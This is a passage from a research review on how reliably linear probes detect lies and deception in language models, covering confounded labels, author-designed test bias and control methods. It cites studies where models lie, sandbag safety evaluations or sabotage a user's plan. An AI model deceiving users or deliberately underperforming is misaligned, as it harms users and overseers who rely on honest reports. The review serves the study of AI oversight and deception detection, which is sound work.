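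They also separate two uses of a detector. An auditor deciding which conversations to examine may benefit from a probe that detects general misbehaviour, even if it doesn't detect lying specifically. The critique is more damaging when a detector is used to support a claim such as "this model doesn't believe it has a hidden goal, with 95 per cent probability", because that use depends much more on reliable labels.

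Broader training data might also help. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks, labelled by whether they contain a knowing falsehood. The paper balances the labels exactly and controls for length and number of messages. These steps address confounds, but the accuracy of the labels still depends on how well the paper established what the model knew.

There is some evidence that detectors transfer between kinds of falsehood. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B trained on any one of five types of truth did well on the other four. They failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and a probe trained on another unusual kind of lie had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the original five types. Training on every kind at once gave high scores on all of them. This shows that one direction can work for all the kinds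 tested, but not how well it would work on a new kind.

### The 2025 deception probe

Many of these studies respond to *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues published in 2025. Chughtai later co-wrote the critique with Smith and Nanda. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe the probe's training data in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The examples come in pairs, in which the same factual statement follows an instruction to "pretend" to be an honest person in one and a deceptive person in the other. The researchers inserted the statement as the model's reply and left out its last five tokens so that the probe couldn't rely on whether the statement was true.

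The training label therefore records which instruction the model received. None of these examples contains a lie that the model told without being instructed to. The design assumes that the instruction puts the model in a state similar to the one it is in when it deceives uninstructed.

According to Smith and colleagues, the insider-trading scenario in the test suite came from earlier work. The team created the role-play scenarios, in which a character has an incentive either to tell the truth or to deceive someone, though von Klinski and colleagues say a 2023 paper on lie detection inspired these scenarios. The suite also included sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. In the role-play and insider-trading settings, the deceptive examples are what the model says in character, so the doubts about role-play apply to them.

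Natarajan and colleagues report that the probe had an AUROC above 0.96 in settings such as insider trading and sandbagging. The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive replies with a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive replies caught to 73.2 per cent but did not affect the AUROC.

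The probe also flagged some completely honest replies, and later researchers found that it often flagged fiction and harmless role-play. In the retest by von Klinski and colleagues, its AUROC was 0.862 when true and false answers followed different system prompts and 0.438 when both followed the character's prompt. A probe that mainly detected the instruction would produce this pattern. The AUROC of a second probe, trained on the role-play scenarios instead of the paired instructions, fell only from 0.941 to 0.819.

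A small replication posted online in August 2026 used the released role-play, insider-trading and sandbagging replies to train probes on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes trained on one of these sets and tested on another had an average AUROC of 0.468. This result is weak evidence about the original probe, because the original 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the replies and the small models only processed text containing its deception.

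### One probe or several?

Natarajan and colleagues tested the 2025 method on Gemma 2 9B, using ten datasets from the original study and Liars' Bench, including parts of MASK. They also wrote 16 new pairs of instructions, each for a particular type of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. The table compares the original instructions with whichever new pair did best on each dataset.

| Test set | Original instructions | Best targeted instructions |
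|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Hindsight raises the scores in the right-hand column, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the same dataset. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. But hindsight doesn't explain the whole gain. When the researchers chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best of the 16 on the other half in 45 per cent of trials, compared with about 6 per cent expected by chance.

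Natarajan and colleagues conclude that there are several kinds of deception and that developers should match the probe to the threat. The instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent of the variation in scores across 2,000 probes, and the choice of factual statements for only 2.5 per cent. They take this as evidence that the probes detect intent rather than content. But the two halves of each training pair differ only in the instruction, so a probe that detected the assigned role would also depend mainly on the instruction's wording.

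An example from Natarajan and colleagues supports this second reading. The prompt tells the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and an airline executive asks about software faults in the 737 MAX. The model answered truthfully, but the original probe flagged the answer as deceptive. They suggest that the probe may classify a truthful answer as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. This resembles the confound that von Klinski and colleagues tested with the square brackets.

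Doubtful labels make both the low and high scores in the table harder to interpret. The low score on MASK's known facts could mean that the probe misses lies, that many of the supposed lies are role-play, or both. The probe scores highest on the convincing game, in which a model claims the opposite of what it normally says about itself. That game inspired the test in which Gemini seemed to believe that it was Qwen, so the game's positive examples may not all be lies.

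### New kinds of lie

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as probes on one kind of lie and tested them on others. They used Liars' Bench replies from Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. In the training data, the system prompt told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and got wrong a statement it otherwise got right. No statement appeared in both the training and the test data.

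With the most data and full access to the model's layers, the probes averaged an AUROC of 0.99 on new statements of this kind and 0.67 on three other kinds of lie. One of the three was the convincing game. In the other two, the user declares a harmful purpose, and the model either denies knowing an answer or gives a different one from usual. When the model gave a different answer, the AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral.

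With more training data, the probes tended to transfer slightly worse, while their score on the kind of data they were trained on kept rising. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes partly learn the effect of being told to lie. For Llama, the probes transferred best to the convincing game, where the system prompt may also tell the model to lie.

Wrong labels could also explain the near-chance results. In an earlier version of the different-answer setting, Smith and colleagues saw a Gemma model choose a wrong option and then say that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that meant to deceive the user would be unlikely to admit this. Liars' Bench has since revised this setting, but Cooney and colleagues also report wrong labels in the harm-pressure data. A score near 0.5 on that data could therefore reflect a probe that doesn't transfer, labels that don't record lies, or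 both.

Lies about new subjects are a much easier test for a probe than new kinds of lie. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history with an AUROC of 1.0 in a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template that all three subjects shared.

### Lies with verified beliefs

Cooney and colleagues compared prompted lies with lies told by their 13 model organisms. The prompted lies were answers to trivia questions that the model got right under a neutral prompt. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest replies it labels honest. Guessing gives 0.5.

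| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, model organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, model organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 deception probe, retrained | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The retrained 2025 probe was almost useless at its chosen threshold, but it still ranked lies above honest replies 75 per cent of the time, so part of its failure came from the threshold.

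Fine-tuning doesn't fully explain these failures either. When the researchers prompted an ordinary model to lie about the user's gender, the 2025 method was again near chance, so it seems to have had trouble with this style of lie. The did-you-lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning did harm its performance. Because the beliefs were verified, wrong labels are a less likely cause of the failures. A language model that read the organisms' reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the researchers had kept only replies whose reasoning revealed the belief, which favoured this method.

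### Identical words, one of them a lie

Al Zami and colleagues examined the harm-pressure setting in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. For Llama, 125 of the 139 lies were such denials. A rule that only checked whether the reply denied knowledge had an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations.

They therefore selected the replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer." For Llama, 78 of these were lies, because the model had shown elsewhere that it knew the answer, and 112 were honest. A probe can't separate the two groups by their wording. The label also depends on whether the model gives the right answer when there is no pressure, which researchers can check.

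The team tested two ways of finding a direction without labelled lies. For persona directions, they took the difference between the average activations of a model playing deceptive characters and one playing honest ones. For the knowledge direction, they inserted the same denial after questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, then took the difference between the average activations for the two sets. Because some random directions also separate the groups fairly well by chance, they compared each AUROC with the level that only 2.5 per cent of random directions exceeded.

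| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Level for random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
| Qwen | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

The knowledge direction beats the random level clearly on Llama and Mistral but only narrowly on Qwen. Gemma's set has 34 lies, too few to tell whether the direction works there. Across the wider benchmark, a persona direction transferred better than ordinary probes on three of the four models. On Llama, it averaged 0.916 across datasets, while probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.983 on that dataset and 0.732 on the others. When the wording was held fixed, however, the persona direction did no better on Llama than the best random directions. Much of its apparent success on lies about knowledge came from detecting denials.

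Even here a confound may remain, because the lies and the honest denials are responses to different questions. The questions a model can answer may differ in subject or phrasing from those it can't, and a direction could track that difference rather than whether the model knows the answer.

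## Does it matter that the author of a method also builds its test?

Confounds and wrong labels are faults in a dataset no matter who built it. But when the people who propose a probe also design its test, they can choose among datasets and settings after seeing some results, or build data that happens to suit their method. The test may then favour the probe even if every label is right and no other feature correlates with the label.

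### The best of ten equal options

Building a test involves many small decisions. The researcher has to settle on the wording of a template, a rule for discarding unclear items, a layer and a threshold, and there are usually several reasonable options for each. Suppose a probe's true accuracy is 70 per cent and the researcher tries ten versions of a dataset, each with 200 test texts. The standard error of each score is about 3.2 points, so the scores will differ by chance even if the versions are equally difficult. For k independent scores with mean μ and standard error σ, the highest is on average about

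μ + σ·e_k

where e_k is 0.56 for two scores, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for twenty. The best of the ten versions will therefore show an accuracy of about 75 per cent. On new texts made to the same recipe, the probe would be back at 70.

When options share test texts, as different layers do, their scores tend to rise and fall together. The gain from picking the best option is then multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the scores, so with ρ = 0.5 the five points become 3.5. The gain is larger when the texts come in groups. A test set of 20 scenarios with ten versions each can have a standard error of 8 points, and the best of ten such sets would beat the average by about 12 points.

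The same thing happens in comparisons with a rival method. If an author tries ten variants of a new probe and runs an equally good older probe once, each of the eleven scores is about equally likely to be the highest, so the new probe comes out ahead about 91 per cent of the time.

This can happen without the author intending it. *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) points out that researchers who get a bad result from their own method will probably look for a bug, but may accept the same result from a competing method without checking. The corrections are legitimate, but only the researchers' own method receives them.

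Nguyen et al. and Nayan et al. both picked the best layer for an evaluation-awareness probe by its score on the test data. Some layers may really be better than others, but we can't tell from that score how much of the best layer's lead is luck.

### Data that suits the method

A dataset's structure can also favour one method. Suppose one probe averages its score over all 100 tokens of a text and another takes the highest token score. Each token's score has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. In one dataset, the author makes each positive text by inserting a single telling word, which raises the score at that token by 5. In the other, the concept affects the whole text and raises every token's score by 0.5. The approximate AUROCs are as follows.

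| Where the concept appears | Probe that averages | Probe that takes the highest |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| Every token | 1.00 | 0.8 |

Neither dataset has a confound. An author who thinks of deception as a single false claim inside a long honest answer would naturally invent the second probe, build the first dataset, and find that the probe works. The result is correct for that kind of deception, but it can't show how common it is.

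The probe of von Klinski and colleagues does very well or very badly on their dataset of characters, depending on whether a lie is defined as contradicting the assistant's beliefs or the character's. Their probe and their test are based on the same definition, and a team that started from the other one would probably have built a different test.

### The same model, different conclusions

Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, measured how much design decisions matter when the vectors stay the same. They compared seven sentence encoders, which turn sentences into vectors, on nine linguistic tasks, such as telling whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They repeated this with four types of probe and six training sizes, from 2,000 to 100,000 sentences. If these choices didn't matter, the encoders that scored well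 in one setting would also score well in the others.

The encoders' scores at different training sizes had an average correlation of 0.81 to 0.85 when the probe was logistic regression, a small neural network or a random forest, and 0.67 when it was naive Bayes, a simpler classifier. Changing the type of probe could matter more than changing the training size. Logistic regression and the neural network agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.79, but the correlations between naive Bayes and the other three averaged only 0.20 to 0.32. These averages are probably somewhat too low, because Eger and colleagues counted correlations with a p-value above 0.2 as zero, which with seven encoders means any correlation weaker than about 0.55.

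Eger and colleagues also varied the balance between classes, but this seemed less critical and they left it out of the main experiments. Logistic regression with 10,000 examples agreed best with the other settings. The least stable training sizes were 2,000 and 100,000, although 100,000 is the standard size in SentEval. They warn that the settings that agree best with the others don't necessarily give the right answer. Still, their results mean that an author could change a new encoder's rank just by changing the probe, and a reader who saw only one setting wouldn't know.

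Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, changed the dataset instead. They studied an image classifier trained to recognize 365 kinds of scene, using two public collections of images with labelled objects, ADE20k and Pascal. One method they used, NetDissect, names each neuron after a concept that strongly activates it. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different names with the two collections. Neuron 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. A neuron can respond to more than one thing, but the concept from the other collection usually scored below NetDissect's threshold for a match.

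For each of 32 concepts, the team also found one direction in the activations using ADE20k and another using Pascal. The directions detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal. But the two directions for the same concept were, on average, nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity of about 0.08. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect this is because the collections differ in content. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12 per cent of Pascal images and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k images. Some of the disagreement may also be noise from training, which one could measure by comparing two directions trained on separate halves of the same collection.

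The team did not create either collection, so the choice between existing datasets can by itself lead to a very different explanation of the same model. Researchers who write their own data have further choices to make.

### What remained across 113 datasets

A 2025 study of sparse autoencoders shows how a real gain on individual datasets can disappear in a broader test. Researchers had hoped that the autoencoders' learned features would correspond to concepts and so make better probe inputs than raw activations. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 classification datasets, with tasks including recognizing front-page headlines and identifying an athlete's sport. They trained logistic regression probes on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the classes, and compared them with five standard methods trained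 on the activations of Gemma-2-9B.

To avoid choosing a method in hindsight, they imitated a practitioner with several methods available. For each dataset, they selected the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and only then measured its AUROC on the test data. They did this once with only the standard methods and once with the autoencoder probes added. With ample, balanced training data, they selected an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding these probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

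The autoencoders did no better in conditions where the team had expected them to help. Adding them brought no meaningful improvement on average with as few as two training examples or with very unequal classes. For two other conditions, wrong training labels and altered test data, the team compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression. The autoencoder probe gave no advantage with wrong labels, and it often generalized worse to altered test data, such as prompts in another language.

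An earlier report by Bricken and colleagues found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on a single dataset. One explanation Kantamneni and colleagues suggest is that this dataset was one of the few where autoencoder probes win. When both kinds of probe read only the last token, the autoencoder probes won on 2.2 per cent of datasets. The team couldn't check whether the earlier dataset was one of these few because they didn't have access to it.

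The other explanation is a weak baseline. Bricken and colleagues had used the highest value of each feature across all the tokens. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their datasets, the autoencoder probes won 19.6 per cent of the time against standard probes that read only the last token. They then added a standard probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and used validation data to choose between the one-token and many-token versions of both the autoencoder and standard probes. The autoencoders' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent, so more than half of their apparent wins had depended on which baseline the researchers included.

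Kantamneni and colleagues used layer 20 because the standard methods did best there, which may have put the autoencoders at a disadvantage. But they also narrowed down the autoencoder settings by average test score, which favours the autoencoders. One of them, Rajamanoharan, was also lead author on the paper that introduced the type of autoencoder they tested on Gemma, so the team had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

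### Measurements from computational biology

Computational biologists have studied the same problem for longer, because their field produces many competing methods for analysing data and journals expect new methods to be compared with existing ones. In *The self-assessment trap*, Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011) argued that this makes researchers the judges of their own work, and that their methods come out best in "an unreasonable majority of cases". They surveyed 57 papers in which researchers assessed their own methods, and found none that presented a method as good but not the best. Most of the papers that reported the best performance used only one or two measures of it. When papers used more than two, most methods did not come first on all of them.

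New methods could win so often simply because they are better. To separate progress from bias, Buchka and colleagues looked at methods for cleaning up data from a device that measures chemical marks on DNA. They found pairs of methods that the newer method's authors had compared and other researchers later compared again. They called a later comparison neutral if its authors had developed neither method. The table gives the share of comparisons that the newer method won.

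| Unit of comparison | By the newer method's authors | Neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Whole papers | 94.7% (18 of 19) | 64.3% (49.5 of 77) |
| Separate analyses within papers | 83.2% (136.5 of 164) | 61.2% (408.5 of 667) |

With ties counted as half a win, the newer methods were better on average, but by much less than in their authors' own papers. Buchka and colleagues treat the survey as an illustration. They didn't search the literature systematically, and the person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral. They also couldn't calculate confidence intervals, because the same methods and papers appear in many comparisons.

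Part of the drop can come from how journals select papers. If they publish a method only when it outperforms the alternatives, some published methods will have done so by luck, and those will do worse the next time even if their authors made every choice in advance.

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) took two methods for the same task, reproduced the results in each paper, and then evaluated each method using the other paper's datasets, competitors and measures. They did this for two tasks, identifying cancer subtypes and finding genes whose activity differs between conditions. Three of the four methods did worse on the other paper's test, mainly because the datasets were different.

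Both cancer papers drew on the same public archive, but one used 34 datasets and three competing methods, while the other used 10 datasets and nine competing methods. The two teams also prepared the data differently and used different settings for the one competing method they shared. Nießl and colleagues point to other possible causes of the drop besides partiality. Teams differ in their expertise and in the applications they have in mind, so a method may do worse elsewhere because its new users know it less well.

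Evidence from machine learning suggests the same, though less clearly. In *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation*, Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan (2026) examined 28 studies of methods for choosing a model's input variables. On average, the new methods beat every competitor on 78 per cent of the datasets reported. The share was 100 per cent in studies from before 2010 and 68.5 per cent in those from the 2020s. The earlier studies used an average of 3.4 datasets and 2.6 competitors, and the later ones used 11 datasets and 7.7 competitors. Part of this decline is expected because beating eight competitors is harder than beating three. But if all the methods were equally good, a new one would beat seven competitors on only one dataset in eight, whereas the studies with seven competitors report wins on 63 to 83 per cent. Real improvements in the methods could explain some of that gap.

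The size of the bias in these fields can't be used to estimate its size for probes. It might be larger for probes, because biologists mostly select from existing data, whereas probe researchers often write the examples too. The comparison is also loose because many probe papers claim that a model represents truth or recognizes when it is being tested, rather than that a method beats its competitors. For those papers, the equivalent of a neutral comparison is another team's attempt to find the same signal in different data.

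A team that sets out to show that a probe fails has the same freedom as the probe's inventors, because it can try several altered datasets and report the one with the largest drop in the probe's score. Servedio and colleagues, for example, probably lowered the probes' scores by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly about half the time.

### What authors can do about it

People who define a concept, as McKenzie and colleagues did with "high-stakes", are often best placed to write examples of it. Outsiders may write a more impartial test, but of a slightly different concept. The aim is therefore to use authors' knowledge while limiting the choices they can make after seeing results.

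Releasing the data and code lets others check those choices. Nießl and colleagues could run their experiment only because four teams had published working code, which most of the papers they considered lacked. Cooney and colleagues found the threshold error in the 2025 deception probe in the same way. But a released dataset doesn't show how many earlier versions the authors discarded, so they need to report that number too.

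Authors can also commit to a probe, layer and threshold before they look at the test data. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) argues that this is difficult for new methods, because without earlier results their creators probably don't know enough to plan the study properly. It also warns that information can leak from the test into the method when the creators already know the datasets, even if they never train on them. A workable compromise is to develop the probe freely on one set of scenarios, write down every setting, and then test it once on scenarios that someone else has written in the meantime.

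The most demanding remedy is to let others run the test. In *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017) describe a comparison as neutral if its main purpose is to compare methods, its authors prefer none of the methods and know them about equally well, and they choose the data and measures on rational grounds. They concede that these conditions are very hard to meet. Neutral authors must still make design and analysis choices, and *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) shows how much the ranking of methods in one such study varies with them.

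In computational biology, organizers of public challenges keep the answers secret until participants submit their predictions. In CASP, the best known of these challenges, teams predict protein shapes that experimenters have determined but not yet published. Schwartz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critical assessment in the age of AI*, credit CASP with major progress but note that teams who submit repeatedly can still adapt to the hidden answers, which is why some organizers limit the number of submissions. A challenge for probes of factual truth could work similarly, but one for deception would first need answers that the organizers could trust.

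Two teams with rival probes can compare them without waiting for an organizer. If both release their data, each team can run both probes on both test sets, as Nießl and colleagues did. They could also write the comparison together, as experts in two curve-fitting techniques did.

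## Which checks expose a confound in a new dataset?

Researchers can check a new dataset for confounds before anyone else tests it. No single check finds every confound, and a probe can pass several checks while relying entirely on length or tone, so it matters which explanation of a high score each check rules out.

### Control tasks

A probe with many parameters can learn almost any set of labels, whether or not the activations represent the concept. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a measure of this called selectivity. They probed ELMo, a 2018 language model, for each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by recognizing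 each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Smaller neural network | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network's 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the same network can learn nearly 93 per cent of a random assignment of labels. Low selectivity means that the probe could have reached its score by memorizing, but doesn't prove that it did. Shrinking the network raised selectivity, but dropout, then the most popular way of restraining such probes, did not do so reliably.

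Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe's higher accuracy on the first layer may come from word identity being easier to read there.

Control accuracy, however, reflects more than the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe reached 74.5 per cent on random tags, which made it look like the least selective method tested, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain information about a random task. Activations do reveal which word the model is processing, and the random tag depends only on that word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*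 (2020) also objects that control tasks are unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in ordinary text but has only one control tag, so the best strategy for the control task is memorization.

The more serious limit for a self-constructed dataset is that random labels break the label's link to the confound as well as to the concept. In the earlier example, 90 per cent of positive texts are long and 90 per cent of negative ones are short. Length matches a random label only half the time, so a probe that reads only length scores 90 per cent on the real task and 50 on the control, for a selectivity of 40. The probe that reads the concept with 70 per cent accuracy has a selectivity of 20. Choosing by selectivity would therefore favour the length probe, just as choosing by accuracy did. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, goes too far in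 treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

*Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) probed the sparse autoencoder features of Llama 3 8B for parts of speech. Accuracy was 0.88 with real tags and 0.54 with a random tag for each word, and the paper concluded that the identity of the word plays a minor role. But a probe on the model's input layer, where the activation represents a word or piece of a word without its context, also reached 0.88, so knowing the word is evidently enough to get that score. The random-tag control rules out memorizing arbitrary tags, but a probe can still use the word to predict its real tag because most English words usually appear as the same part of speech.

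*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative to accuracy and selectivity. It measures how short a message could convey the labels to someone who already has the activations, so a probe that needs a complicated rule scores worse. Like accuracy and selectivity, this measure does not expose a confound that is easy to read from the activations, because such a confound also allows a very short message.

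### Shuffling labels within a confound

A researcher who suspects a particular confound can design a control around it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer. Transplants from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position, so position predicts the labels as well as before but nothing else does. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Position alone therefore doesn't explain their scores, though another confound still might.

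The same method works for text length. The researcher shuffles labels among the long texts and, separately, among the short ones. In the worked example, a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still score 90 per cent by using length, so a probe trained on the real labels would score no higher if it used only length.

The comparison should use AUROC rather than accuracy, because accuracy can miss a concept signal that the activations contain in addition to length. If that signal is right 70 per cent of the time, the most accurate rule still follows length whenever the two conflict, so the real probe and the control both score 90 per cent. But the signal helps to rank texts of the same length, so the best real probe has an AUROC of about 0.94, against 0.90 for the control.

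### Control datasets

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, changed the data used to train the model rather than the data used to train the probe. Their models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier researchers had been able to probe such models for a sentence's tense, and took this as a sign that the models used tense for the task. To test this inference, Ravichander et al. built a control dataset in which every sentence was in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help a model distinguish the answers. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object, and trained comparison models on equally large samples of the original data.

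The probes did almost equally well on networks trained on ordinary data and networks trained on a control dataset, in which the probed property could not help with the task. For one type of network, accuracy on tense was 82.9 per cent with ordinary training and 82.8 per cent with the control dataset. Across four networks and three properties, the control dataset never lowered the probe's accuracy by more than 2.7 points. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, accuracy on tense fell to between 60 and 63 per cent, but was still about the same whether or not tense could help with the task.

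The software that sorted the sentences agreed with existing tense labels only 89 per cent of the time, so some present-tense sentences probably remained. Ravichander and colleagues avoided this problem with an artificial task in which a model compared the first letters of two strings. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. The letter did not affect the answer, but a probe could still detect it well above chance.

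If a probe does equally well on a model trained on a task that didn't require the property, its score can't show that the original model relies on the property. A large drop would suggest that the original task made the model more likely to represent it. Neither result shows whether the probing dataset has confounds, since both models are probed with the same dataset. The method also requires training a new model for every property, which is rarely feasible with a large language model. Belinkov still recommends control datasets for sentence properties, because it is less clear how to build control tasks for them than for word properties.

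### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline, run on the same split as the probe, measures how well wording alone predicts the labels. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used three such baselines in a study of what a user's request would require from a model with access to tools. They gave each request three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something, such as by making a booking. They trained linear probes on activations from 1,600 requests, taken at the last token before the model replies.

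They then tested the probes on 920 ordinary requests and 220 with misleading wording. In one misleading request, the user says that a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and asks how many it lists. The title suggests looking up an inventory, but the request already contains the answer. The table gives the share of requests for which a classifier got all three labels right. Guessing would get all three right for 12.5 per cent of requests.

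| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Bag-of-words (which words and word pairs occur) | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Words and short letter sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence vectors from a separate text encoder | 84.1% | 37.3% |

A classifier that uses almost no information about word order scores 83 per cent, so most of the probe's 94 per cent can be achieved from vocabulary. The probe's score is therefore weaker evidence that the model represents what a request needs than it would seem without the baselines. Still, the best baseline was wrong on 129 of the 920 ordinary requests and the probe on 55, so the probe must have been right on at least 74 of the requests that baseline got wrong.

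On misleading requests, the gap between the probe and bag-of-words doubles to 22 points, far more than sampling noise would explain. The probe therefore uses information that these baselines couldn't extract from the same training data, but that information may be a confound rather than the requirement itself. Llama's activations reflect grammar and the relations between words, so a confound such as "the request contains the number it asks about" could help the probe without helping bag-of-words. A stronger baseline would be a different language model fine-tuned on the same 1,600 requests.

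The fall from 94 to 60.5 per cent suggests that wording influences the probe too, since a misleading title should not affect a probe that detects only the requirement. Almost all of the fall comes from two of the three questions. On requests designed to mislead about processing, the probe was right about processing 67 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent on ordinary requests. For outside information, the figures were 73 and 97 per cent.

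Some of the drop in accuracy may be because the misleading requests are harder, or because GPT-5 wrote them in a style unlike the training data. To separate these causes from the effect of the misleading phrase, one could retest each request with only that phrase changed, for example by calling the report "Cable List". If accuracy recovered, the phrase caused the drop.

The probe scored 97 per cent on whether a request changes something, even when the wording was misleading. But Choo and colleagues labelled requests by their verbs, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even if the user intends to book one. The high score is good evidence that the probe detects which verbs ask for a change, but not that it detects the user's intention, because the labels don't record intention.

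A baseline at chance means only that the features it uses don't predict the label. In the evaluation-awareness study by Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, the probe beat a baseline that used prompt length, but this left most aspects of format untested. A high baseline doesn't prove that the probe relies on confounds, because many concepts are expressed in words. A request for a calculation, for example, will often contain "calculate". The researcher should check whether the words with the largest weights in the baseline belong to the concept, as "calculate" does here and "sorry" would not.

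### Crossed designs and paired opposites

After identifying a confound, a researcher can measure how much the probe depends on it with a test set that crosses the confound with the label. The researcher should report accuracy separately for each combination of the two, as Devbunova did for benchmark format, because an average can hide a total failure in half of them. If accuracy is similar in every combination, the probe doesn't depend much on the confound. If accuracy is high only where the confound agrees with the label, the probe is predicting the confound rather than the label.

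The number of combinations doubles with every added yes-or-no feature. Three such confounds and a yes-or-no label make 16 combinations, or 400 texts at 25 per combination. Some combinations are hard to write naturally, and when a language model rewrites texts to fill them, the rewriting can leave its own traces. The researcher should therefore run the text-only baseline again on the crossed data.

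Choo and colleagues balanced their labels across subjects in half of their training data. They had a model write eight requests for each scenario, one for every combination of their three labels, so a request about flights was as likely to need a calculation as not. The other half came largely from existing benchmarks and was less balanced. For example, requests that needed only a calculation came from a set of school maths problems, so the style of a maths problem could predict the label. The researchers acknowledge that their design can't rule out every stylistic shortcut.

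Paired opposites control for features that the researcher hasn't named. Each pair consists of two texts that are as similar as possible but have different labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Italy". The measure is the share of pairs in which the positive text scores higher. For a linear probe with weights w, this depends only on

w·(v⁺ − v⁻)

where v⁺ and v⁻ are the activations of the positive and negative texts. Whatever topic, length and layout contribute equally to both activations cancels out, so a probe that relied only on these would be reduced to guessing.

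When paired texts differ only by an edit, that edit can itself be a confound. If the positive text in every pair contains the word "evaluator", for example, the probe can pass by detecting that word or anything the model associates with it. The scenario families of Choo and colleagues are not pairs in this sense, because the eight requests differ in more than the words that determine their labels. Researchers can also change only the confound, for instance by adding a polite opening, and check that the probe's score stays about the same.

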